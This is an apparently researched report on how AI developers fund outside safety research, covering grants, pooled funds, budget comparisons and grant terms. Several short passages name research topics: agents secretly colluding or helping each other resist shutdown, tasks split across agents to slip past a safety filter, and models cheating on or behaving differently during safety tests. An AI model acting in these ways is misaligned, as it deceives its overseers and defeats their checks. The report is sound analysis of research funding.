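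OpenAI offered $5 million for research on AI and teenagers, with a limit of $1 million per project. Researchers could study how AI use affects teenagers' emotions and friendships, or test safeguards meant to protect them. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), reviewers would look for projects that could produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favoured AI companies. They would also consider how well a project complemented OpenAI's internal research. This criterion states an intention to add to the company's work rather than replace it, but it is not evidence that the grants did so.

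OpenAI was due to notify the winners by 13 November 2026, but searches in early December found no public list. The programme may remain hard to check even after the research is finished. OpenAI is paying for it directly, so the grants will not appear in the nonprofit's tax return. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report, but publishing their findings is strongly encouraged rather than required.

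OpenAI's most recent pledge makes a stronger commitment to openness. In November 2026, the company promised $2 million to an international network of scientists who study how AI affects children. The teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

#### The policy research projects

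In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI from more than 400 proposals. They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, an average of about $71,000 in cash per project. This is a small sum for the publicity it brought. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation, well-known American policy groups from different parts of the political spectrum.

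Only some of this is safety research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another recipient, works on nuclear and biological dangers, and The Korea Times lists AI safety among the subjects of the "social resilience" projects. But Yonsei University in Seoul will study politics, using AI to read the records of South Korea's parliament and assess how well legislators oversee the government. The projects last six months, and the results should appear in 2027.

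#### The Safety Fellowship

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is the company's second attempt to support individual researchers. The first, the superalignment fellowship of 2023, gave students money for a year of research. The new fellowship is shorter and ends in February 2027, but its fellows also work closely with mentors from OpenAI. They can work remotely or use a workspace at Constellation, the Berkeley organisation that also hosts Anthropic's fellows.

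OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a stipend, computing support and API credits, but its announcement did not state the size of the stipend or the number of fellows. Priority subjects included privacy, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Applicants could come from fields such as social science and cybersecurity, and OpenAI prioritised research ability over formal qualifications.

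Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can test models through the public interface but would probably struggle to study how OpenAI trains a model or decides that one is safe to release, which limits what they can learn about the company. A fair assessment of the results will have to wait until some months after February, because papers often appear well after the work ends.

### The OpenAI Foundation

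The nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, used to be a very small funder. Its total expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants to ensure AI ‘benefits all of humanity’* (2026). It granted $363,333 in 2022, $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024.

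In 2024, about $6.3 million of this money, or 82 percent, went to safety research through the superalignment grants, the payment to the Center for AI Safety and a $1 million contribution to a pooled fund. In 2025 the foundation gave away more than five times as much in total, but almost all of it went to the local charities. Safety research can have received at most a few percent, unless the foundation split the charity grants across two years in its accounts.

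Most of the planned growth began in 2026. The foundation's pledge to spend at least $1 billion within a year covers several programmes, and its earlier promise of $25 billion for health and AI resilience has no deadline. By early December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a New York Times report. By that account, it had reached the $1 billion target early in approvals but not yet in payments.

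It is unclear how much of the $1 billion is for outside safety research. The only published figure for AI resilience is the "more than $130 million" that Zaremba reported as close to completion. That figure covers four areas, of which model safety is only one. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, more than three times the whole Fast Grants budget. But the foundation has not said that the split is equal, and equipment to protect hospitals from a pandemic could easily cost more than a group of AI researchers.

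Zaremba also described a change of view that could affect the split. In OpenAI's early years, he wrote, its staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He now considers that problem critical but only one part of what society needs. For model safety, he wants independent institutions that test models, public systems for checking that companies use them safely, and more alignment research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

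The foundation had promised to name its AI resilience grantees soon. In autumn 2026, its home page still showed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on the programme and had no list of grants. The foundation has been much more open about its separate community grants. It committed $50 million to local charities in 2025 and another $50 million in 2026, and on 1 October 2026 it named all 163 of the 2026 recipients.

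The foundation's 2026 tax return should identify the American organisations that received resilience grants that year. The nonprofit signed its 2023 return in November 2024 and its 2024 return in November 2025, so the names will probably not become public until late 2027 unless it publishes them sooner.

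## Pooled funds: who pays, who chooses and who receives

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who receives grants from their own programmes. A pooled fund can stop a developer from picking its own grantees, but only if the administrator is independent and the donors stay out of the decisions. Three pooled funds with money from developers differ on both points.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety fund |
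|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Size | Over $10 million | Over £27 million, up from £15 million | Up to $10 million |
| Donors that are developers or their affiliates | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI (£5.6 million), Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Google DeepMind, Google.org |
| Other donors | Philanthropists | Governments, philanthropists, investors | A public research agency, philanthropists |
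| Administrator | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute | Schmidt Sciences |
| Who selects | Reviewers not named | Independent panel and a selection board; donors may add their own scores | Not stated in the call |
| Applications and awards | First round by invitation; second round over 100 applications, 11 awards | Over 800 applications, 101 shortlisted, 60 awards | Awards due in autumn 2026 |
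| Topics | Tests of dangerous abilities, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content | Alignment and control of AI systems | Safety of large groups of AI agents |
| Publication of results | Public, subject to checks for hazardous information | Depends on the donor and the project | No rule in the call |

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They paid into the AI Safety Fund along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives a total of over $10 million but not each donor's share, so it is unclear whether the developers contributed most of the money. The $1 million that OpenAI's nonprofit gave to a pooled fund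 in 2024 may have been part of OpenAI's contribution.

The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, ran the fund at first. In April 2024 it began the first round of grants, for new ways to test what frontier models can do and what harm they might cause. Meridian approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed models, so grantees couldn't use the money to examine a new model while its release could still be delayed. The results were to be public.

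By early 2025 the fund had helped to produce two tests for biological risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images. It measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory, because such help might let someone with little training work on a dangerous virus. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, they were still unpublished in June 2025, pending a review of whether they could help an attacker. Both tests are useful to the fund's donors, who need to check their own models for these abilities.

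The second round was more open, with the fund inviting proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. It received over 100, and in December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, which had received a total of more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming (an AI agent secretly pursuing its own aims) without access to the agent's internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The other winners include the University of Toronto, the California Institute of Technology, the University of Illinois and FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won again, for new projects.

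The fund lost its independent administrator between the call and the announcement. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own industry body, now manages the money, including what the philanthropists gave. Meridian's closure made some change necessary, but the donors could have looked for another independent administrator. The Forum described the selection of the 11 winners as rigorous but did not say whether Meridian had made the choices before it closed. There is no sign that the Forum favoured anyone, but a researcher whose proposal threatens the developers' shared interests can no longer count on someone outside the industry to judge it.

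The Forum did not say how much money remains, but it plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". This gives the administrator more say than an open call would, because somebody has to decide which bottlenecks are urgent. With the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, the Forum is also funding a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with either an AI model or only the internet. It has left the decision about when to release the results to an independent board of biosafety and security experts. A similar board could choose the fund's remaining grantees.

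### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) administers the Alignment Project, which began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Anthropic was also a founding backer. In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total and almost half of the new money. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined at the same time. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives no amounts for these other donors, so the developers' combined share is more than a fifth, but how much more is unclear.

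The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5 percent of the total. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

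Most applicants failed at the first stage, where UK AISI's experts, called research sponsors, had one week to judge short outlines of the projects. Each shortlisted applicant then had about a month to improve the proposal with a sponsor's help. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, because they might have argued for ones they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions.

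#### Does OpenAI's money influence the selection?

To back up its promise not to influence selection, OpenAI wrote that its grant only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that receive money. The dates support this, since a donor that joins after experts have assessed every proposal has much less chance to affect their judgement. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, UK AISI planned to decide in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February.

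The project's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may review and score the full applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions take these reviews into account. OpenAI may never have used this option.

Suppose the panel ranked all 101 shortlisted proposals and other donors' money covered the top 48. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 more average grants. If it went to the proposals ranked 49th to 60th, OpenAI would have increased the number of funded projects, but the panel's ranking would still have decided which ones they were. If OpenAI instead picked its 12 favourites from the 53 unfunded proposals, all 12 would still be "already-vetted", but OpenAI would have chosen its own grantees. OpenAI's statement rules out the second version. Outsiders can't confirm this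 from UK AISI's announcement, which covers the donors and the projects but doesn't show which donor funded which project.

In at least one case, a donor's money went to a particular group of projects. The Canadian government promised $1 million (Canadian) through CIFAR, a research institute (Government of Canada, 2025). CIFAR then funded four Canadian projects through its own research programme, at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This is a reasonable use of Canadian public money, but it means the Alignment Project is partly a shared application system for separate funders. A developer could use the same arrangement to support only the work it liked.

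The terms can differ between donors too. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funding source and the type of project. Companies that apply may receive venture capital in exchange for equity, and UK AISI warned that these projects might face extra limits to protect commercial information.

UK AISI could make OpenAI's claim easy to check by stopping donors from scoring applications, spending donors' money strictly in the order of the panel's ranking, and publishing which donor paid for each project. It should also keep its records of the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded, so that researchers could compare those applicants with the winners without a developer's help.

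#### Advisers and topics

Some of the project's advisers also have links to developers. UK AISI says its expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus". One adviser, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted months before OpenAI became a donor. Another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. UK AISI's guidance does not give the advisers a role in choosing grantees, so they probably influence the research topics instead. Academic advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant to develop an AI system with less capacity to act on its own goals. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

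The project funds research on how to build AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop those that do. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to lists of research ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, but the project also accepts proposals on other subjects. Many of the funded projects are theoretical. Ben Van Roy at Stanford will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

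This research is unlikely to embarrass a particular company, because a theorem about training in general doesn't show whether OpenAI tested its latest model properly. A developer could sincerely support the Alignment Project and still find it comfortable to fund for this reason.

In February 2026, UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August, it had posted a notice on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. This left the hundreds of researchers rejected in the first round with no second round to enter, and the 60 winners could not count on another grant from the same source.

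### The multi-agent safety fund

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also supports the fund. The partners have not published how much each is contributing.

The research concerns how many AI agents with different owners interact. A group of agents may be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself. For example, a safety filter might block an agent from carrying out a harmful task but miss the same task when several agents each do an innocent-looking part. Researchers can also study whether agents might secretly collude or help each other resist being switched off. The fund gives special weight to realistic simulations because safeguards are hard to compare without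 them.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic donor rather than a developer, manages the fund's operations. Grants last one or two years and are worth up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. If every grant were that large, the $10 million fund could support only ten projects. Applications closed on 8 August 2026. The call does not identify who will score applications or specify whether Google DeepMind has a vote.

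The donors had already settled much of what the fund would pay for, regardless of who scores the applications. The call for Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites three papers as its inspiration, from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its long list of exclusions includes work on the alignment or internal workings of a single agent, on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, and on policy without a technical element. A proposal to study whether a developer's model behaves differently when it is being tested would be ineligible.

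A narrow call is sensible. Schmidt Sciences explains that other programmes cover some of the excluded topics, and $10 million would not go far across the whole of AI safety. It also says the money is for work that markets would not otherwise do. That rule is useful for a fund with a developer among its donors, since Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to make its own agents reliable and could pay for that research itself. But the rule will be hard to apply, because reviewers would have to guess what companies would do anyway.

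### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Pooling protects researchers better against one donor's interests than against interests that all the donors share. If a grantee showed that OpenAI's newest model cheats on safety tests, OpenAI could reject her next application to a programme it ran itself, but not to a pooled fund with an independent panel. The other developers might even welcome a result that embarrassed a rival. But if she showed that no developer's safety tests can be trusted, all of them would have the same reason to dislike the result. She would be safer in a fund where governments and charities make the decisions than in one run by the developers' industry body.

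By this standard the Alignment Project has the strongest protection of the three, even though its donors can score applications. The AI Safety Fund had an independent administrator until June 2025 and now has the weakest protection. The multi-agent fund is harder to rank because its partners have not explained who selects the grantees. The tobacco companies' research councils showed decades ago that an intermediary alone is not enough protection.

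Even when a fully independent panel selects the grants, donors decide which funds to support. A developer can therefore give millions to alignment theory and nothing to research on its own release decisions, without rejecting any applications. These choices change how much money is available for each subject, whether or not researchers change what they study in response.

Pooled funds also still depend on donors giving again. Without another £5.6 million from OpenAI, a future round of the Alignment Project would lose about 12 average grants, so its administrator has a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. Grantees have fewer independent alternatives than the number of funds suggests, because the donors overlap. Schmidt Sciences supports all three funds, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each given to two. Donors could reduce the pressure to please them by committing money for several rounds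 before they know what the first grantees will find.

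## How large the funding is beside developers' own budgets

Developers' pledges are hard to add up because the headline amounts include other donors' money, cover different periods and are sometimes missing. The estimates below count each pledge in the year the developer announced it, except that they count only half of Google DeepMind's multi-agent fund in 2026 because its grants last up to two years. They exclude funding for research on the economy and general science, as well as the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, whose safety share is unknown.

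Estimated outside safety money, in millions of dollars:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7–15 | Under 1 | Up to 2 | 15–20 |
| Anthropic | Up to 2.5 | No amount known | 6–13 | 18–24 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Up to 2.5 | No amount known | No amount known | Up to 5 |

OpenAI's range for 2023 is wide mainly because it is unclear how much of the $10 million for superalignment grants Eric Schmidt paid. The lower figure assumes that he paid half, and the higher one that he paid nothing. The higher figure also attributes a quarter of the AI Safety Fund to OpenAI, as if the fund's four corporate founders had paid for all of it equally. For 2026, the lower figure covers the Alignment Project and the two programmes on children and teenagers. The higher one adds the policy projects and a guess of $3 million for the Safety Fellowship, which assumes 20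 fellows at Anthropic's monthly rates.

Most of Anthropic's total is the estimated $25 million cost of its fellowship so far. Probably between a quarter and a half of that was spent in 2025. The 2026 figure consists of the remainder plus $5 million for wellbeing research. It excludes Anthropic's undisclosed contribution to the Alignment Project. Some readers may also doubt that such closely supervised fellowships count as outside research, and without the fellowship, Anthropic's known total for 2026 is $5 million.

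Google's figure for 2026 is a maximum because it assumes that its partners in the multi-agent fund pay nothing. If the five named backers paid equal shares, Google DeepMind and Google.org would together contribute about $2 million a year. The three developers' combined total for 2026 is therefore roughly $30 million to $50 million.

### Revenue or research spending

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is about 0.04 percent of a year's revenue at the company's 2025 run rate of $20 billion. A run rate scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year, so it overstates the year's revenue for a company that is growing fast. The grant is about 0.06 percent of OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue, which was $13.07 billion according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

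Research and development (R&D) is a better denominator because it covers the company's spending on creating and studying its models. Zitron, a journalist who obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, reports R&D of $19.18 billion in 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report with nearly the same figure. The Financial Times first received the numbers from Zitron and then confirmed the accounts with people familiar with them, so both reports describe the same documents.

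| OpenAI's budget | Amount | Alignment Project grant ($7.5 million) | All outside safety money announced in 2026 ($15–20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the 2025 run rate | $20 billion | 0.04% | 0.08–0.10% |
| Actual revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | 0.06% | 0.11–0.15% |
| R&D in 2025 | $19.18 billion | 0.04% | 0.08–0.10% |
| R&D in 2025 without payments to Microsoft | $8.59 billion | 0.09% | 0.17–0.23% |

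The last row excludes the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D, which Zitron thinks went mostly to training models. This comparison is arguably fairer because outside grants pay largely for people. Excluding the payment roughly doubles the percentages, but they remain well below 1 percent.

These figures compare 2026 pledges with 2025 budgets. OpenAI's R&D spending was $7.81 billion in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, so the true shares for 2026 are probably lower. A single year's share can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's nonprofit made safety grants in 2024 equal to about 0.08 percent of the company's R&D spending that year, while the only new programme OpenAI announced in 2025 was equal to about 0.01 percent of that year's spending.

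Anthropic's budgets became public through its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares on a stock market. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. Its funding of outside safety research was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of revenue in 2025 and no more than 0.07 percent in 2026. The percentage fell because revenue grew far faster than the funding, which also rose.

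Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. Doubling this gives about $11.9 billion in research spending for the year. That is almost certainly too low, because it omits researchers' pay and Anthropic's computing bill rose sharply in the third quarter. The outside safety money is only 0.15 to 0.20 percent of even this low figure.

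The share is harder to estimate for Google DeepMind, because it belongs to a much larger company whose research also covers search, phones and driverless cars. If DeepMind spends at least half as much on R&D as OpenAI did in 2025, Google's funding of outside safety research is at most about 0.05 percent of DeepMind's R&D spending.

### The ratio of outside to internal safety spending

None of these percentages shows how a developer divides its safety budget between its own staff and outsiders. Most R&D money makes models more capable, and only part of it makes them safer. The ratio that matters is:

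*outside safety spending ÷ (R&D spending × the share of R&D that goes to safety)*

These sources don't show how much OpenAI and Anthropic spend on their own safety research. When OpenAI announced the Alignment Project grant, it said it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research but gave no amount. Zitron's breakdown of OpenAI's accounts has no line for safety, and the Tom's Hardware breakdown of Anthropic's computing doesn't separate safety from other research.

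The table below shows how many cents each company spends on outside safety research for every dollar of internal safety work, under three assumptions about safety's share of R&D. It uses OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025, the $11.9 billion estimate for Anthropic, and each company's outside safety funding for 2026.

| Assumed safety share of R&D | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8–10 cents | 15–20 cents |
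| 5% | About 2 cents | 3–4 cents |
| 10% | About 1 cent | About 2 cents |

The range is therefore about 1 to 20 cents per dollar. The low end is more likely if safety includes everything a developer does to make its models behave well, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and building filters to catch misuse, and the high end if it includes only research on severe risks. A developer could change its ratio substantially by changing the definition, which is a good reason to distrust any future figure that doesn't define safety.

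Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Such research is expensive, whereas a mathematician working on the theory of training may need little more than a salary.

Anthropic's funding looks larger when measured in people rather than dollars. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If 5 percent of them work on safety, that is 265 people. The 200 or so fellows, at four months each, have done about 67 years of work since March 2025, the equivalent of 38 people working full time. That would be about one fellow for every seven safety staff, a much higher ratio than the 3 or 4 cents in the dollar that the table gives on the same 5 percent assumption. However, fellows are less experienced than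 permanent staff.

### What API credits cost

Developers usually value API credits at list price, the amount a customer would pay for the same use. The cost to the developer is normally lower. It depends on the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and on how much of the credit the researcher uses:

*cost = list price × (1 − gross margin) × share used*

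At an assumed gross margin of 60 percent, a $50,000 credit costs the developer $20,000 if the researcher uses all of it and $10,000 if half of it expires.

| Gross margin | Cost of $50,000 in credits, all used | Half used |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (assumed) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 43% (OpenAI, 2025) | $29,000 | $14,000 |
| 12% (Anthropic, first half of 2025) | $44,000 | $22,000 |
| 85% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | $7,500 | $3,750 |

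The OpenAI margin is calculated from the revenue and cost of revenue in Zitron, and the Anthropic margins are estimates by Tom's Hardware. All three are averages across a whole business, so the cost of a particular researcher's queries could be quite different. Based on the Tom's Hardware estimates, a credit with the same face value cost Anthropic about a sixth as much in 2026 as it had a year earlier.

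The formula assumes that the developer has spare computing capacity, but Anthropic's prospectus states that "customer demand exceeds available compute". If a researcher's queries take capacity that a customer would have paid for, Anthropic loses the sale, and the credit costs it close to the list price. A credit used on spare capacity overnight might cost it almost nothing.

The value to the researcher also differs, depending on what they would have spent anyway. Someone who would have spent $50,000 on the same model saves the full amount, while someone who would have spent $5,000 gains less. For these reasons, credits belong in a separate column from cash. The 2026 estimates count only up to $1 million in credits, for OpenAI's policy projects, so valuing them at cost would barely change the total.

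### The Genesis Mission and cyber defence

How credits are valued matters far more when developers give them to other causes. On 8 October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in scientific research. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The largest pledge, $1 billion, came from the chipmaker Nvidia.

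The companies promised computing credits and software rather than cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House fact sheet did not give the period covered, how the support would be divided among agencies or how it was valued. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* adds that it is unclear how the companies will reserve computing for scientists when demand from paying customers is already so high. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including credits, expertise and direct funding. The October pledges may include some of the same support, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

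At face value, OpenAI's pledge is at least ten times the outside safety money it announced in 2026. Anthropic's $150 million pledge runs for three years, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*, so it is worth $50 million a year, two to three times the company's outside safety money. But if serving the scientists costs Anthropic only 15 cents for every dollar of credit, the pledge costs it $7.5 million a year, less than half of what it spends on outside safety. Anthropic's priorities look quite different depending on which figure is used, and the fact sheet doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

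OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access for cyber defence is larger still, at least 50 times its 2026 safety funding. The cost of the subsidy depends on whether users get the models free or at a discount, and on how many take up the offer. Like much of the Cybersecurity Grant Program, the access helps protect ordinary computer systems and doesn't pay anyone to study the safety of OpenAI's models.

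Both commitments also bring the developers users, some of whom may later become paying customers. A grant to a theorist who studies deception in AI systems doesn't bring in users. This may partly explain why the science and cyber pledges are so much larger, although credits are also easier to give away in bulk.

Anthropic's matching of employees' donations could eventually far exceed its funding of outside safety research. The company recorded about $2 billion in charges for this matching in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra. The charges are an accounting value rather than cash. If 1 percent of that value reached outside safety researchers, it would roughly equal what Anthropic's own programmes give them in a year.

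### Developers' share of all outside safety funding

A programme that makes up a very small share of a developer's spending could still provide a large share of the field's income. Most of the rest comes from philanthropists and governments. Their total is harder to establish than the developers' because funders define safety differently and a government institute's budget may cover its own staff as well as outside researchers.

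If the three developers provide $30 million to $50 million a year, their share depends on the size of everything else:

| Other outside safety funding per year (assumed) | Developers' share |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 23–33% |
| $200 million | 13–20% |
| $400 million | 7–11% |

The lowest assumption may well be too low. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million for Epoch AI alone is about half of what all three developers provide for outside safety research in a year, though not all of Epoch AI's work is safety research. On these figures, developers are an important minority funder of the field, and philanthropists and governments together pay for most of it.

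Counting the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI could raise the developers' share of funding for outside safety research. If other funding is $200 million and the three developers provide $40 million, their share is 17 percent. Adding a quarter of the foundation's $130 million in resilience grants, if that much is for model safety, would raise the share to about 27 percent. Adding all $130 million would raise it to 46 percent. How the foundation is classified therefore matters about as much as measuring what philanthropists and governments spend.

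Developers' share of the funding also understates how much some researchers depend on them. Unlike a study of a published model, a study of an unreleased one requires the developer to grant access, so the developer can block it even if a philanthropist provides all the money.

### How wrong the estimates could be

Outside safety funding would still be a tiny part of developers' budgets even if these estimates were far too low. To equal 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending, the company's outside safety funding would have to be $192 million a year, about ten times what it announced in 2026. OpenAI also pays outside evaluators under contracts whose value it doesn't publish, but those payments would have to exceed $170 million a year to bring the total to 1 percent.

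Developers also very likely spend more on safety inside the company than outside it. For the two to be equal at OpenAI, internal safety work could cost no more than $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of R&D spending. That might pay for a few dozen researchers, with almost nothing left for computing.

Other comparisons are much weaker. Anthropic appears to spend a larger share of its research budget on outsiders than OpenAI does, but that depends on counting its fellows as outsiders and on an estimate of what they cost. The developers' share of the field's total funding could be from under 10 percent to nearly half. There is also no reliable trend over time, because one large announcement can multiply a developer's total for a year.

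Because the funding is small, it could directly displace little of a developer's own safety spending. If safety would otherwise have received 5 percent of R&D spending, and every dollar given to outsiders came out of that budget, the budget would fall by only about 2 percent at OpenAI and 3 to 4 percent at Anthropic. Outside funding could displace more than that only indirectly, for example if managers or regulators accepted a well-publicised grant as a reason not to expect more from the company itself.

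Grants that are small relative to a developer's budget can matter much more to the recipients. The average award in the AI Safety Fund's second round was at least $450,000, an amount OpenAI spent on R&D about every 12 minutes in 2025. That could be most of a year's income for a nonprofit with four or five researchers.

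## What grant and fellowship agreements require

A nonprofit that gets much of its annual income from a developer has good reason to accept the developer's conditions. Few of those conditions are public. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with paid testers, but for grants and fellowships the best evidence is mostly application pages and programme terms. The main terms of one research contract, for the FrontierMath benchmark, are also public because the recipient described them after a controversy.

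This makes it impossible to say how common any clause is. A developer has more reason to publish generous terms than restrictive ones, so the lack of a ban on criticism in the public documents is only weak evidence that the private ones lack one too. The documents below also come only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the pooled funds may use quite different terms.

OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* is an undated page for grant applicants, probably for the 2023 Superalignment Fast Grants. It links to a template agreement, but OpenAI told applicants that the template was only an example and that it would often negotiate different terms. OpenAI would generally give money to universities as a gift. The template therefore would not show what most winners signed.

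OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are much more detailed. Anthropic has published full rules for its AI for Science credits, which are not for safety research. The table compares both documents with two of OpenAI's more recent calls for proposals.

| Programme | Publication of results | Ownership of results | Overhead | Funder's power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research grants (undated) | Expected | Not stated | Up to 10% of direct costs at universities | Yearly review of some longer grants |
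| OpenAI cybersecurity grants (2023) | Intended, but no explicit duty | Not stated; applicants own their proposals | Not stated | Broad |
| OpenAI mental health grants (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Recipient's own policy | Not stated |
| OpenAI teen development grants (2026) | Encouraged | Not stated | Up to 10% of the grant | Not stated |
| Anthropic science credits (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At any time |

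### Publication and reporting

The undated OpenAI page sets light requirements for grantees. They send a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end, usually the paper itself, and OpenAI expects them to make their results public. The page gives OpenAI no right to read a draft or delay its publication.

Universities accept more than this in ordinary sponsored research, where they let sponsors see papers before publication. Some also let the sponsor delay publication, commonly for no more than one to three months, so that it can remove confidential data or apply for a patent. OpenAI has much more power over its paid testers, who need its written approval to publish, because without a deadline a funder could block a paper by not replying.

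Recipients of OpenAI's teen development grants must send the company an update in the first quarter of 2027, and OpenAI wants it to include early findings where appropriate. If a team found that heavy use of ChatGPT makes some teenagers lonelier, OpenAI could start fixing the product months before the paper appears. It could also use those months to prepare a public defence, or decide not to fund the team again. Because publication is optional, OpenAI might be the only reader of the full report.

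Recipients of Anthropic's science credits must take part in surveys and interviews, whose results Anthropic may analyse and publish in anonymous form. The company therefore gets research on its users, whatever the scientists discover.

### Ownership, confidentiality and publicity

Under OpenAI's cybersecurity grant terms, applicants keep all intellectual property in their proposals. The terms do not mention code written later with the grant, but they are the entire agreement between the two sides and transfer no rights to OpenAI, so grantees most likely own their results too. That is better for grantees than a sponsored research agreement that gives the sponsor an option to license the results.

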